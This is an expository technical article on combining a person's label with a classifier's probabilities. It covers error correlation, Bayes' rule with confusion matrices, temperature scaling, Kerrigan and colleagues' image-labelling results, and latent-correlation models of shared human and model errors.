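# Combining correlated human and model predictions into a single decision

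## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A person and a machine-learning model often judge the same case, such as a scan, a loan application, a photograph, or a post that may break a website's rules. If only one decision can follow, the two judgements must be combined. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have all worked on rules for doing this, mostly in the hope that people and models make mistakes on different cases, so that one can correct the other. How much a rule can help depends on how much their mistakes overlap and on whether any information available at the time indicates which judgement is right.

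*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a bear that a person labelled "dog". An image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, gave bear a probability of 0.86, which a correction for the overconfidence common in such networks lowered to 0.78. The model was right in this case, but nobody knows in advance whether the person or the model will be right about a given photograph. The rule used in the paper to combine the two predictions gave bear a probability of 0.74. The person's answer had shifted some probability towards dog, but not enough to change the decision.

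Such a network outputs a set of *classifier probabilities*, one number for each possible label, which sum to one. The person supplied a single word. This imbalance is typical because asking people how confident they are in every possible label is impractical, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) note in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*.

### Who makes the final decision

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic workflows for using a person and a model together, only one of which merges their answers. In assistance, the most popular, the person sees the model's output and then decides, as a radiologist might with image-analysis software. In combination, both give an answer, and a formula or a further model merges them. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, using classifications from volunteers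 and a neural network. In delegation, each case goes to either the person or the model. Online content moderation often works like this, with a model catching the obvious violations and a person ruling on the ambiguous posts.

The choice between assistance, delegation and combination by a rule affects which judgements are available to combine. With assistance, the person merges the model's answer with their own, so the answer they give may already contain the model's. Delegation saves labour, but each case receives only one of the two judgements. Combination by a rule requires a human judgement on every case, but it leaves two separate answers on record, and simple arithmetic can show what a rule could achieve with them.

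### How much room there is for a gain

Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of cases right. Those two figures do not settle how well the pair could do, because the mistakes may or may not fall on the same cases. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they overlapped completely, both would be wrong on 20%. The *error correlation* places a pair on this scale: it measures how much more often the two are wrong on the same cases than chance would give, with 1 for complete overlap. For this pair,

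P(both wrong) = 0.04 + 0.16 × error correlation,

where 0.16 is the distance from the chance level of 4% to the maximum of 20%. The rest of the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers follows, because each row and column must still add up to 80% right and 20% wrong.

| Error correlation | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Either-right rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
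| 0 | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The last column is the *either-right rate*, the share of cases on which at least one of the two is right. No rule that chooses between the two answers can do better than this. (With more than two labels, a rule that merges probabilities can occasionally exceed it. If the person answers "dog" and the model is torn between bear and wolf with bear slightly ahead, the merged answer may be wolf, which neither had put first.)

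Real pairs fall near the middle of the table. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and the model on 65.3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions. Both were wrong on 22%, which gives an error correlation of about 0.4 and an either-right rate of 78.0%. Choosing between two sources' answers can improve on the better source by at most the share of cases on which only the weaker one is right. Here that is 12.7 percentage points, a large gain, but reaching it would require always picking correctly.

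Success is usually called *complementarity*, which means that the combined decision is more accurate than the better of the two predictors alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) use the word in much this sense in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and describe the evidence for it as mixed and dependent on context. A much easier test requires the combined decision only to be more accurate than the unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains that this test is too easy because a person can pass it by always following a more accurate model, and then, law and ethics aside, it is unclear why the person is involved. Steyvers and colleagues use another standard, which requires a person paired with a model to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of models.

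### Why two bare votes are not enough

If the pair with unrelated mistakes and an either-right rate of 96% votes yes or no with a fixed weight on each vote, the combined answer is always the heavier voter's answer. When the two agree, the weights make no difference, and when they disagree, the heavier vote wins. With equal weights, a coin toss settles each disagreement, which puts the accuracy halfway between the two voters. Kerrigan and colleagues also note that a weighted majority vote of two predictors can never be more accurate than both of its components. A third voter makes improvement possible because two can outvote one. For example, the majority of three independent voters who are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time.

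So a pair needs some information about who is right when they disagree. An obvious candidate is confidence, which psychologists have studied in pairs of people, who have the same difficulty with ties. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) used data from 29 pairs of men who had to spot which of two brief displays contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Taking the more confident answer beat the better member alone when the two were similarly reliable, but did worse once the weaker member's sensitivity to contrast fell below about 60% of the stronger member's. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it favored the wrong answer, and did worse than individuals.

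How reliable an answer is can also depend on which answer is given. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show a fracture. A person and a model each miss 40% of the fractures but never report one that isn't there, so each is right on 80% of the X-rays. If their misses are independent, the rule "fracture if either reports one" is right on 92%. The rule works because a "fracture" from either is stronger evidence than a "no fracture" from the other. A single fixed weight per labeller cannot express this difference, but it can be recorded in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a labeller gives each label for each true label. In this example, the person's matrix has "fracture" for 60% of the X-rays with a fracture and 0% of those without, and "no fracture" for 40% and 100%.

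### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the model's probability with the person's confusion matrix. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% is 4 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one label is true divided by its probability if the other label is true.

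Say a photograph shows either a bear or a dog, and the model puts 70% on bear, or odds of 7 to 3. The person answers "dog". From past cases, this person answers "dog" for 80% of dogs and for 20% of bears, so the likelihood ratio for bear is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter:

7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12

Odds of 7 to 12 give bear a probability of 37%, so the decision is dog. If the model had put 90% on bear, odds of 9 to 1 would have dropped to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the decision would have been bear. The decision switches at 80%, where the model's confidence equals the person's accuracy. In both versions the person answered "dog" and the model favoured bear, yet the decisions differ, which fixed weights could not achieve. The rule that Kerrigan and colleagues used on the real bear photograph extends this arithmetic to sixteen labels.

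The calculation takes the model's 70% at face value, which is reasonable only if the model has *calibration*. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) defines a predictor as calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability p, the true proportion is p. For example, 80% of the cases given 80% turn out true. A calibrated model can still be useless. If half the photographs show bears, a model that puts 50% on bear every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues treat calibration in this sense as the weakest form. In the strongest form, the stated probability is the true one for each individual case.

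The calculation also used the same 80% and 20% for the person regardless of the model's output. This assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is known, the person's answer gives no further information about the model's answer. For photographs of bears, the model must be no more likely to mislabel the ones the person mislabels than the others. A few badly blurred photographs are enough to violate this assumption, because both the person and the model are more likely to mislabel them.

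Conditional independence does not imply an error correlation of zero. In the X-ray example, the two predictors' misses were unrelated among the broken bones, so conditional independence held. But both predictors made all their mistakes on broken bones, so their errors had a correlation of 0.25 over the whole set. They were both wrong on 8% of X-rays, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. A confusion matrix can account for some labels being harder than others, but not for individual cases that are hard for both predictors.

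When conditional independence fails in this way, the usual result is *double counting*, which means treating evidence that both predictors share as two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the model puts 80% on bear and the same person answers "bear". Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by a likelihood ratio of 4, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. If the person relied only on the same rounded ears that produced the model's 80%, the second answer adds nothing and the probability should have stayed at 80%. The decision is the same in this case, but the confidence is far too high, which matters when there is a third source to combine or when a mistake would be serious. People also double count. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates the key test results, and who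 then counts those results again.

One way to avoid double counting is to estimate the dependence and build it into the rule. Steyvers and colleagues do this with a *latent correlation*, the correlation between the underlying strengths of evidence of two predictors. Nobody can observe these strengths directly in a person, so a statistical model must infer them from answers and confidence ratings. The latent correlation is a different quantity from the error correlation. For example, suppose the two strengths of evidence follow a joint bell curve, and each predictor errs when its own strength falls below a cut-off. Two predictors with 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.5 then have an error correlation of about 0.3.

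### Why raw agreement misleads

How often the person and the model agree doesn't by itself show that they judge in the same way, because accurate predictors agree often whatever they have in common. Two predictors whose mistakes are unrelated will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of cases if each is right 95% of the time, and on 52% if each is right 60% of the time.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, *error consistency*, is Cohen's kappa, a long-established statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

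κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For accuracies p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The pair in the middle row of the table above is both right on 72% of cases and both wrong on 12%, which counts as 84% agreement. The expected agreement is 68%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of zero means the pair overlaps as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means it overlaps less than that.

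κ equals the error correlation whenever the two predictors are equally accurate, but only then. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in this case, κ is also the share of responses that one predictor would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce the overlap. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. For example, if one predictor is 95% accurate, another is 60% accurate, and the weaker one shares every mistake of the better one, κ is only about 0.15, which looks like near-independence. Yet the either-right rate is 95%, the same as the better predictor's accuracy, so choosing between their answers cannot improve on the better predictor alone. A low κ is therefore a sign of room for improvement only if the two are about equally accurate.

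Sample size is also a problem, because human answers are expensive to collect. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval around κ still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials. They conclude that the difference between human and machine errors is probably real, but that many published differences between vision models are too small to distinguish from noise.

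## Merging one label with a classifier's probabilities

The combined probability of 0.74 for the bear comes from a rule by Kerrigan and colleagues. They designed it to work when there are few past cases for learning how reliable the person and the model are. The rule uses a confusion matrix for the person and a correction for the model's confidence.

### Deriving the rule

Write h for the person's answer, m for the model's list of probabilities and y for the true label. Bayes' rule gives

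P(y = j | h, m) ∝ P(h | y = j, m) × P(y = j | m)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every label and divides each result by the total to make them sum to one. This step involves no assumption, but the first factor is almost impossible to estimate. It is the chance that the person gives this answer when the photograph shows j and the model produced exactly this list of probabilities. Estimating it would take a separate confusion matrix for every possible list.

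Conditional independence removes the difficulty. Under that assumption m drops out of the first factor, and an ordinary confusion matrix can supply what is left:

P(y = j | h = i, m) = φ(i, j) × m(j) / Σₖ φ(i, k) × m(k)

Here φ(i, j) is how often the person answers i when the truth is j, m(j) is the model's calibrated probability of j, and the sum runs over all the labels. The rule doesn't need a separate term for how common each label is, because a calibrated probability already reflects that.

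Suppose the possible labels are bear, dog and cat, and the person answers "dog". In past cases this person said "dog" for 5% of bears, 90% of dogs and 10% of cats. These percentages need not sum to 100% because each describes a different set of photographs. The table shows the rule applied to a fairly confident model and to a very confident one.

| | Bear | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person says "dog" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
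| Fairly confident model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.035 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| Combined probability | 0.16 | **0.80** | 0.04 |
| Very confident model | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.0485 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Combined probability | **0.72** | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Both models rank bear first, but the person's answer of "dog" changes the result only for the first model, which gives bear a probability of 0.70. This person is 18 times more likely to say "dog" for a dog than for a bear, so bear wins only if the model's probability for bear is more than 18 times its probability for dog. That ratio is 3.5 for the first model and 48.5 for the second.

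### Correcting the model's confidence

Exaggerated probabilities can therefore change the decision, and neural networks often produce them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. A likely cause is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training penalty by moving its probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so.

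The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is *temperature scaling*, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

new m(j) = m(j)^(1/T) / Σₖ m(k)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the very confident model's 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. With these values and the same human answer, the rule gives dog a probability of 0.68. So if that model is overconfident to this degree, the decision should have been dog.

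To fit T, one takes labelled cases not used in training and picks the value that gives their true labels the highest probability overall. Scaling never changes the order of the labels, so the model's first choice and accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other correction in the same linear family has this property. Matrix scaling, a more general member of the family, lets each label's corrected score depend on the scores of all the others. It can change the model's answers, and its many parameters make it harder to fit on a small sample.

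Even a single parameter can be fitted badly when there are few examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the cases used for fitting, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. This can easily happen with ten examples, because a model with an error rate of 6.1% gets all ten right 53% of the time.

Kerrigan and colleagues guard against this with a *prior*, a distribution describing which temperatures are plausible before any data come in. They then choose the most probable temperature given the prior and the data. Their prior is a bell curve for the logarithm of T, centred on a temperature of about 1.65, which reflects the assumption that deep networks are overconfident. If the ten examples contain no mistakes, the data still lower the temperature, but the prior keeps it well above zero.

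### Estimating the confusion matrix

The person's matrix is the larger problem. With sixteen labels it has 256 entries, and ten labelled photographs leave most of them blank. Plain counting also produces zeros. If the person never called a bear "dog" in the sample, the rule gives bear a probability of zero whenever they answer "dog", even if the model's probability for bear is 99.9%.

A *Dirichlet prior* solves both problems by adding imaginary answers to the real ones. Suppose the prior adds ten imaginary photographs of dogs, nine labelled correctly. If the person labels five real photographs of dogs and gets three right, the estimate is 12 out of 15, or 80%, instead of the 60% given by the real answers alone. The imaginary answers affect the estimate less as real ones accumulate.

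The prior that Kerrigan and colleagues chose treats the person as equally accurate on every label and spreads the imaginary mistakes evenly over the wrong labels. They set the person's accuracy to the classifier's accuracy on its own training images. The two need not match, but this choice requires no additional labeling, and the data can correct it later.

Both estimates so far rely on true labels, which may be expensive or may not exist. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the true responses and re-estimating the error rates. They describe it as slow but sure.

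In the version for a person and a classifier, the first step applies the combination rule with the current matrix and temperature to compute the probability of each label for each photograph. The second step treats those probabilities as fractions of a case. The photograph in the upper half of the table would count as 0.80 of a dog that the person called "dog", 0.16 of a bear that they called "dog" and 0.04 of a cat that they called "dog". The algorithm computes a new matrix from these fractional counts and finds a new temperature in the same way. It repeats the two steps until the values barely change.

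Dawid and Skene's model would describe the classifier, like the person, with a confusion matrix. Kerrigan and colleagues instead fit a temperature for the classifier, which preserves its separate probabilities for each case. Without true labels, their algorithm relies heavily on agreement between the person and the classifier to infer which answers are right, so it tends to count their shared errors as correct.

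### Simpler and more flexible rules

The confusion-matrix rule is more detailed than a rule that describes the person only by their overall accuracy, but less flexible than *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that learns a weight for every input. Here the inputs are the model's k probabilities and k indicators, one per label, set to 1 for the person's answer and 0 for the other labels. The method computes a weighted sum of these inputs for each label and converts the sums into probabilities.

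| Rule | Parameters for k labels | 10 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy figure for the person, plus temperature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confusion matrix for the person, plus temperature | k² + 1 | 101 | 257 |
| Confusion matrices for both, labels only | 2k² | 200 | 512 |
| Logistic regression | 2k² + k | 210 | 528 |

(The paper's summary gives k² + 2k for logistic regression, but the weights that its appendix writes out add up to the larger number used here.)

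The connection between the two becomes clear on taking logarithms, which turn the products in the rule into sums:

log P(y = j | h = i, m) = log φ(i, j) + (1/T) × log m(j) + a constant

The confusion-matrix rule is a logistic regression on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, with most of the weights fixed in advance. Each label's score puts the same weight, 1/T, on that label's own log probability and zero weight on the others. An unconstrained logistic regression can choose any weights, including smaller ones for evidence that the person and the model share, but it has to estimate them from the data.

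In the experiments of Kerrigan and colleagues, the two-parameter rule learned from very few examples but often levelled off at a higher error rate. It cannot represent that a person confuses some pairs of labels more than others. Logistic regression did worse than the confusion-matrix rule on the easier of two sets of photographs. It did better on the harder set, but only after several hundred labelled examples. Dropping the priors also increased the amount of data needed. A fully Bayesian version, which averages over all plausible temperatures, sometimes made fewer errors than the version with a single best temperature, but it needed more labelled data and more computation.

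### Results on two sets of photographs

The easier set, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 photographs in ten categories, and about 50 people labelled each photograph. The harder one, ImageNet-16H, has sixteen categories, and its images are distorted at four levels, numbered 80, 95, 110 and 125, with about 7,200 images at each level. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the human labels for both sets.

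Each worker labelled only a small part of either dataset, about 200 images on CIFAR-10H and 50 per distortion level on ImageNet-16H. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore drew one human label at random for each image, so "the person" in the main results is a composite of many people. This could have made the method look better or worse than it is, since a confusion matrix is supposed to describe one labeller. When they fitted a separate matrix to each worker as a check, the combinations performed about as well.

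On CIFAR-10H, the person was wrong on 4.62% of the test images, a network called ResNet-164 on 6.10%, and the combination on 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H at the lowest distortion, the person was wrong on 9.99%, a network called VGG-19 on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.62%. In both cases the model was the weaker partner and still removed about a third of the person's errors. The appendix gives slightly lower errors for the combinations, from averages over 25 random divisions of the data with about 5,000 labelled examples for fitting:

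| Images and network | Person | Model | Labels only | Rule, model uncorrected | Rule, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62% | 11.28% | 4.70% | 4.40% | 3.83% |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 4.71% | 3.05% | 2.78% |
| CIFAR-10H, PreResNet-164 | 4.62% | 5.00% | 4.36% | 2.90% | 2.43% |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62% | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.22% | 2.01% |
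| ImageNet-16H level 80, VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.10% | 6.78% | 7.52% | 6.03% |
| ImageNet-16H level 95, VGG-19 | 14.07% | 12.58% | 9.01% | 9.02% | 7.89% |
| ImageNet-16H level 110, VGG-19 | 22.99% | 15.51% | 14.07% | 12.59% | 11.62% |
| ImageNet-16H level 125, VGG-19 | 39.76% | 22.07% | 21.89% | 19.45% | 19.63% |

All eight pairs achieve complementarity, and so do four more that use another network, GoogLeNet, on ImageNet-16H. Even at the highest distortion, where the person was wrong on two images in five, adding their answers to VGG-19's predictions cut the error from 22.07% to 19.63%. Temperature scaling lowered the combined error in eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception is the pair in the bottom row, where the difference is well within the variation between random divisions.

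The "labels only" column shows a baseline that discards the model's probabilities, keeps its first choice, and fits a confusion matrix to each partner. On CIFAR-10H, this baseline did slightly worse than the better partner alone with three of the four networks, and its advantage with the fourth was negligible. It worked better on ImageNet-16H, but only with many labelled examples. The baseline makes the same decision for every photograph that the person calls a dog and the model calls a bear, however confident the model is. On CIFAR-10H, the model's confidence on each image evidently held most of the useful information about who was right.

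That also helps to explain why the rule needs so little data. With as few as ten labelled photographs, the combination made fewer errors than either the person or the model alone. Ten photographs are too few to estimate a matrix with a hundred entries well, so at that stage the estimates must come mostly from the priors, and a rough figure for the person's accuracy is enough to decide when the model's confidence should prevail. The version without true labels needed more human answers, but it also learned to outperform both the person and the model.

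Ten labelled examples were also enough to make the model's confidence more accurate. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For ResNet-164, it fell from 2.98 percentage points to 1.95 with ten labelled examples and to 1.89 with 5,000.

These are old image networks, from designs published between 2015 and 2017, so we can infer little from their error rates about how much a person could add to a current model. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that other tasks, such as answering questions about text, may not show similar gains. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which are harder to get from today's chatbots. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but calibration gets worse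 with later reinforcement learning and with reasoning step by step before answering. Temperature scaling can help restore calibration here too, given some labelled questions.

### Why equally accurate models make unequal partners

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a model is to a person. Kerrigan and colleagues analyse this with a *confidence ratio*, which is roughly the odds that a predictor gives to the true label. For the model it is m(y) / (1 − m(y)). The person states no odds, so the confusion matrix supplies them as φ(h, y) / (1 − φ(h, y)), where φ(h, y) is how often this person gives the answer they gave when the truth is y. Their Theorem 1 puts a floor under the accuracy of the combination:

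accuracy of the combination ≥ P(model's ratio × person's ratio ≥ 1)

If the photograph shows a bear, the person who said "dog" has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19, so the theorem guarantees a correct decision only if the model puts at least 95% on bear. The model with 0.97 on bear meets this threshold and the one with 0.70 does not, even though bear was the first choice of both. If the photograph shows a dog, the person's ratio is 9, and the model needs to put only 10% on dog. The model with 0.20 on dog meets this threshold, although its first choice was wrong.

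As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. The last step of its proof requires that the probability of the person's answer under the true label and its probability under any wrong label add up to at most one. This holds in the example but not for every matrix. Suppose a person says "dog" for 95% of dogs and 30% of wolves. They call a dog "dog", and the model puts 20% on dog and 80% on wolf. The two ratios are 19 and 0.25, and their product is 4.75, so by the theorem the decision should be correct. But the rule compares 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for dog with 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for wolf, and picks wolf. The appendix also proves a version that compares the true label with its strongest rival, which holds for any matrix.

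To test the effect of confidence, Kerrigan and colleagues applied a range of temperatures to ResNet-164 and VGG-19. The versions of each model gave identical answers, and so were equally accurate, but differed in confidence. The researchers paired each version with the same human labels. At high temperatures, the model's probabilities were nearly equal, so the person's label almost always decided the combined answer, and the combined error approached the person's. At low temperatures, the model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, so no human label could overturn it, and the combined error approached the model's. The fitted temperature lay between these extremes and gave a lower error than either.

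A second theorem bounds the effect of errors in the estimates. If conditional independence holds, the average error in the product φ × m is at most the total error in the confusion matrix plus the model's calibration error. With enough labelled cases, the confusion matrix error will shrink to zero, but some calibration error may remain because a single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration.

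The rule also extends to several people. In *PLACO*, Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) multiply the model's probability for a label by the relevant confusion-matrix entry of each person who answered. Because human answers cost money, their method first predicts each person's answer from the model's probabilities and that person's matrix, then chooses whom to ask using a quantity derived from Theorem 1. Another reason to choose carefully is that adding people did not always raise accuracy in earlier work the paper cites. Multiplying the entries also assumes that people's answers are conditionally independent of each other, so the rule can double count evidence shared among people as well.

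### Testing the assumption of independence

Kerrigan and colleagues assumed conditional independence for simplicity, without expecting it to hold exactly. They cite earlier work showing that a rule built on this assumption can still make the best possible decisions when the assumption is false. This can happen because double counting need not change which label ranks first.

They tested the assumption in two ways. The first used *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the person's label reveals about the model's label once the truth is known. It is zero when the two labels are conditionally independent. On CIFAR-10H the values were between 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for the unconditional mutual information. On ImageNet-16H they rose with the distortion, from 0.12 to 0.31 for VGG-19 and from 0.12 to 0.36 for GoogLeNet. The unconditional figure fell from about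 2.9 to about 1.5 over the same range, so the dependence also grew relative to it. Some of this rise may be an artefact, since estimates from raw frequencies tend to be too high when many combinations of labels are rare, as they are when the person and the model both make many different mistakes.

The second test used the model's probabilities. For each label, it compared the average probability that the model gave to the truth over all images with the average over only the images that the person got right. Under conditional independence the two averages should match, and on CIFAR-10H they nearly did. On ImageNet-16H the model gave the truth a somewhat higher probability on images that the person got right, especially at high distortion. This comparison doesn't depend on counting rare combinations, so it suggests that at least part of the dependence is real.

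The calibration results are also consistent with double counting, though other causes could produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-10H, and on ImageNet-16H at the two lower levels of distortion, the combination was better calibrated than the model alone. At the highest level it was worse, even with about 5,000 labelled examples. With VGG-19, the expected calibration error was 8.46 percentage points for the combination and 7.29 for the model alone; with GoogLeNet, it was 7.98 and 6.54. Nalisnick and colleagues have since proved that the rule's calibration also deteriorates as the model approaches the best possible classifier.

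Kerrigan and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the person with a second network. Combining one network's probabilities with the other's labels often failed to beat the better of the two networks. They suspect that the networks' predictions were too similar, but they did not determine how the gain from combining depends on how different the two predictors are.

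## Measuring how far people and classifiers err together

In their 2022 paper, Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda, Kerrigan and Smyth used a statistical model to estimate latent correlations between the predictions of two people, two networks, or a person and a network.

### The photographs and the people

The researchers used ImageNet-16H, the harder of the two sets on which Kerrigan and colleagues had tested the confusion-matrix rule. It contains 1,200 photographs of chairs, ovens, bears, cats and other things, each at four levels of distortion, for a total of 4,800 images. Each of 145 participants labelled 200 images, choosing a category and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. This produced 28,997 classifications, with at least six for every image.

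Five networks classified the same images: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. The researchers varied the networks' accuracy by giving each one four amounts of extra training on distorted images, from none to ten passes through the data. Some versions were much less accurate than people, but some versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet161 were more accurate than people at high distortion.

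Some images were easy for people but hard for the networks, and others were the reverse. For some photographs, all six participants were right with high confidence, but at most one of the five networks was right. For others, all six participants reported low confidence and at most one was right, but at least four networks were right. These examples are hand-picked, so measuring how common the pattern is takes the statistical model.

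### From hidden evidence to an answer

The model describes how an image's true label might give rise to everything the researchers observed. It has four steps.

First, each of the sixteen labels receives two scores, one for the person and one for the network, which represent the strength of evidence for that label. The pair of scores comes from a two-dimensional bell curve:

(person's score, network's score) ~ Normal(means, σ_H, σ_M, ρ)

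The human and model scores have means a_H and a_M for the true label and b_H and b_M for every other label. The gap between a and b determines how well a predictor can tell right labels from wrong ones. The standard deviations σ_H and σ_M measure the noise, and ρ is the latent correlation. If a bear is half hidden behind a tree, both the person and the network may give "bear" an unusually low score, and a positive ρ captures this. If ρ = 0, the human and model scores are conditionally independent.

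Second, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers can see the network's probabilities, because those are its output, but not the person's.

Third, the person picks a label, most likely the one with the highest hidden probability. A temperature parameter allows for some randomness, such as when someone clicks the wrong category.

Fourth, the person reports low, medium or high confidence. Two cut-offs divide the hidden probability of the chosen label into these levels, and another parameter makes the cut-offs less sharp because people use such scales inconsistently.

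To apply the model, the researchers supply the true labels for some images and withhold them for the rest. They then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws thousands of samples of the unknown quantities, in which values that explain the data well appear more often. If a withheld image is a bear in 74% of the samples, its estimated probability of being a bear is 74%. The same samples show which values of ρ are plausible. Steps three and four apply to both members of a pair of people and are skipped for a pair of networks.

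The randomness in the third step is separate from ρ, so two people can have closely correlated evidence and still make many unrelated slips. This is one reason a latent correlation is not interchangeable with an error correlation. All participants share one set of parameters because each person gave too few answers to fit individual ones. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a 2024 paper on a simpler rule, describes this method as computationally demanding and hard to extend to more teammates.

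### How much a given correlation allows

Steyvers and colleagues also derived a formula for the accuracy of a pair choosing among L labels:

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. After combining and rescaling, the true label's score varies around r, and each wrong label's score varies around zero. The factor φ(x − r) is the likelihood that the true label scores x, and Φ(x)^(L−1) is the chance that all the wrong labels score less. The integral adds up the product of these two factors over every possible x. The two predictors affect the integral only through r, the distance between the average scores of right and wrong labels, measured in units of noise.

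With two labels, the formula reduces to Φ(r/√2). A single predictor that is right 80% of the time has an r of 1.19.

Now take two equally strong predictors and average their scores. Set b to zero for simplicity. The average score for the true label is still a, but the noise partly cancels:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Dividing a by the new standard deviation gives

r = (a / σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

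Combining two predictors multiplies the signal by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is their latent correlation. When ρ is 0.4, the multiplier is 1.195, which raises the signal from 1.19 to 1.42 and accuracy from 80% to 84.3%. The table shows the formula's results for two predictors who are each 80% accurate, with error correlations for the two-label case.

| Latent correlation | Error correlation | Accuracy with 2 labels | Accuracy with 16 labels | Equivalent number of independent predictors |
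|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.3% | 96% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 84.3% | 90% | 1.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 81.9% | 85% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The gains are larger with sixteen labels because being right 80% of the time among that many options already requires strong evidence, and the multiplier applies to the strength of that evidence.

With two labels and equal strengths, averaging the scores means following whoever is more confident. If the two disagree, their scores favor different labels, and the stronger score decides the average. At a latent correlation of 0.4, the pair disagrees on about a quarter of cases, and the more confident predictor is right in about two thirds of those. Bang and colleagues found the same rule helpful for pairs of men of similar ability.

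The formula is optimistic for real people, though. It omits the parameters for the person's choice and confidence rating, so it assumes that their evidence for every label is fully visible. Real people reveal much less, since they give only one label and one of three confidence levels.

### An older way to count sources

The last column of the table comes from decision analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision-maker who receives several estimates of the same quantity with correlated errors. They showed that such a set of sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. When all n sources are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation ρ,

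equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For n = 2, this is 2/(1 + ρ), the square of the multiplier above. The two results describe the same cancellation of noise.

The equivalent number of independent sources never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand sources are equivalent to fewer than 1.43 independent ones, and two sources with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about the same number. So if people's evidence correlates at 0.7 with other people's and at 0.4 with an equally strong network's, adding the network to one person helps as much as adding an unlimited number of people.

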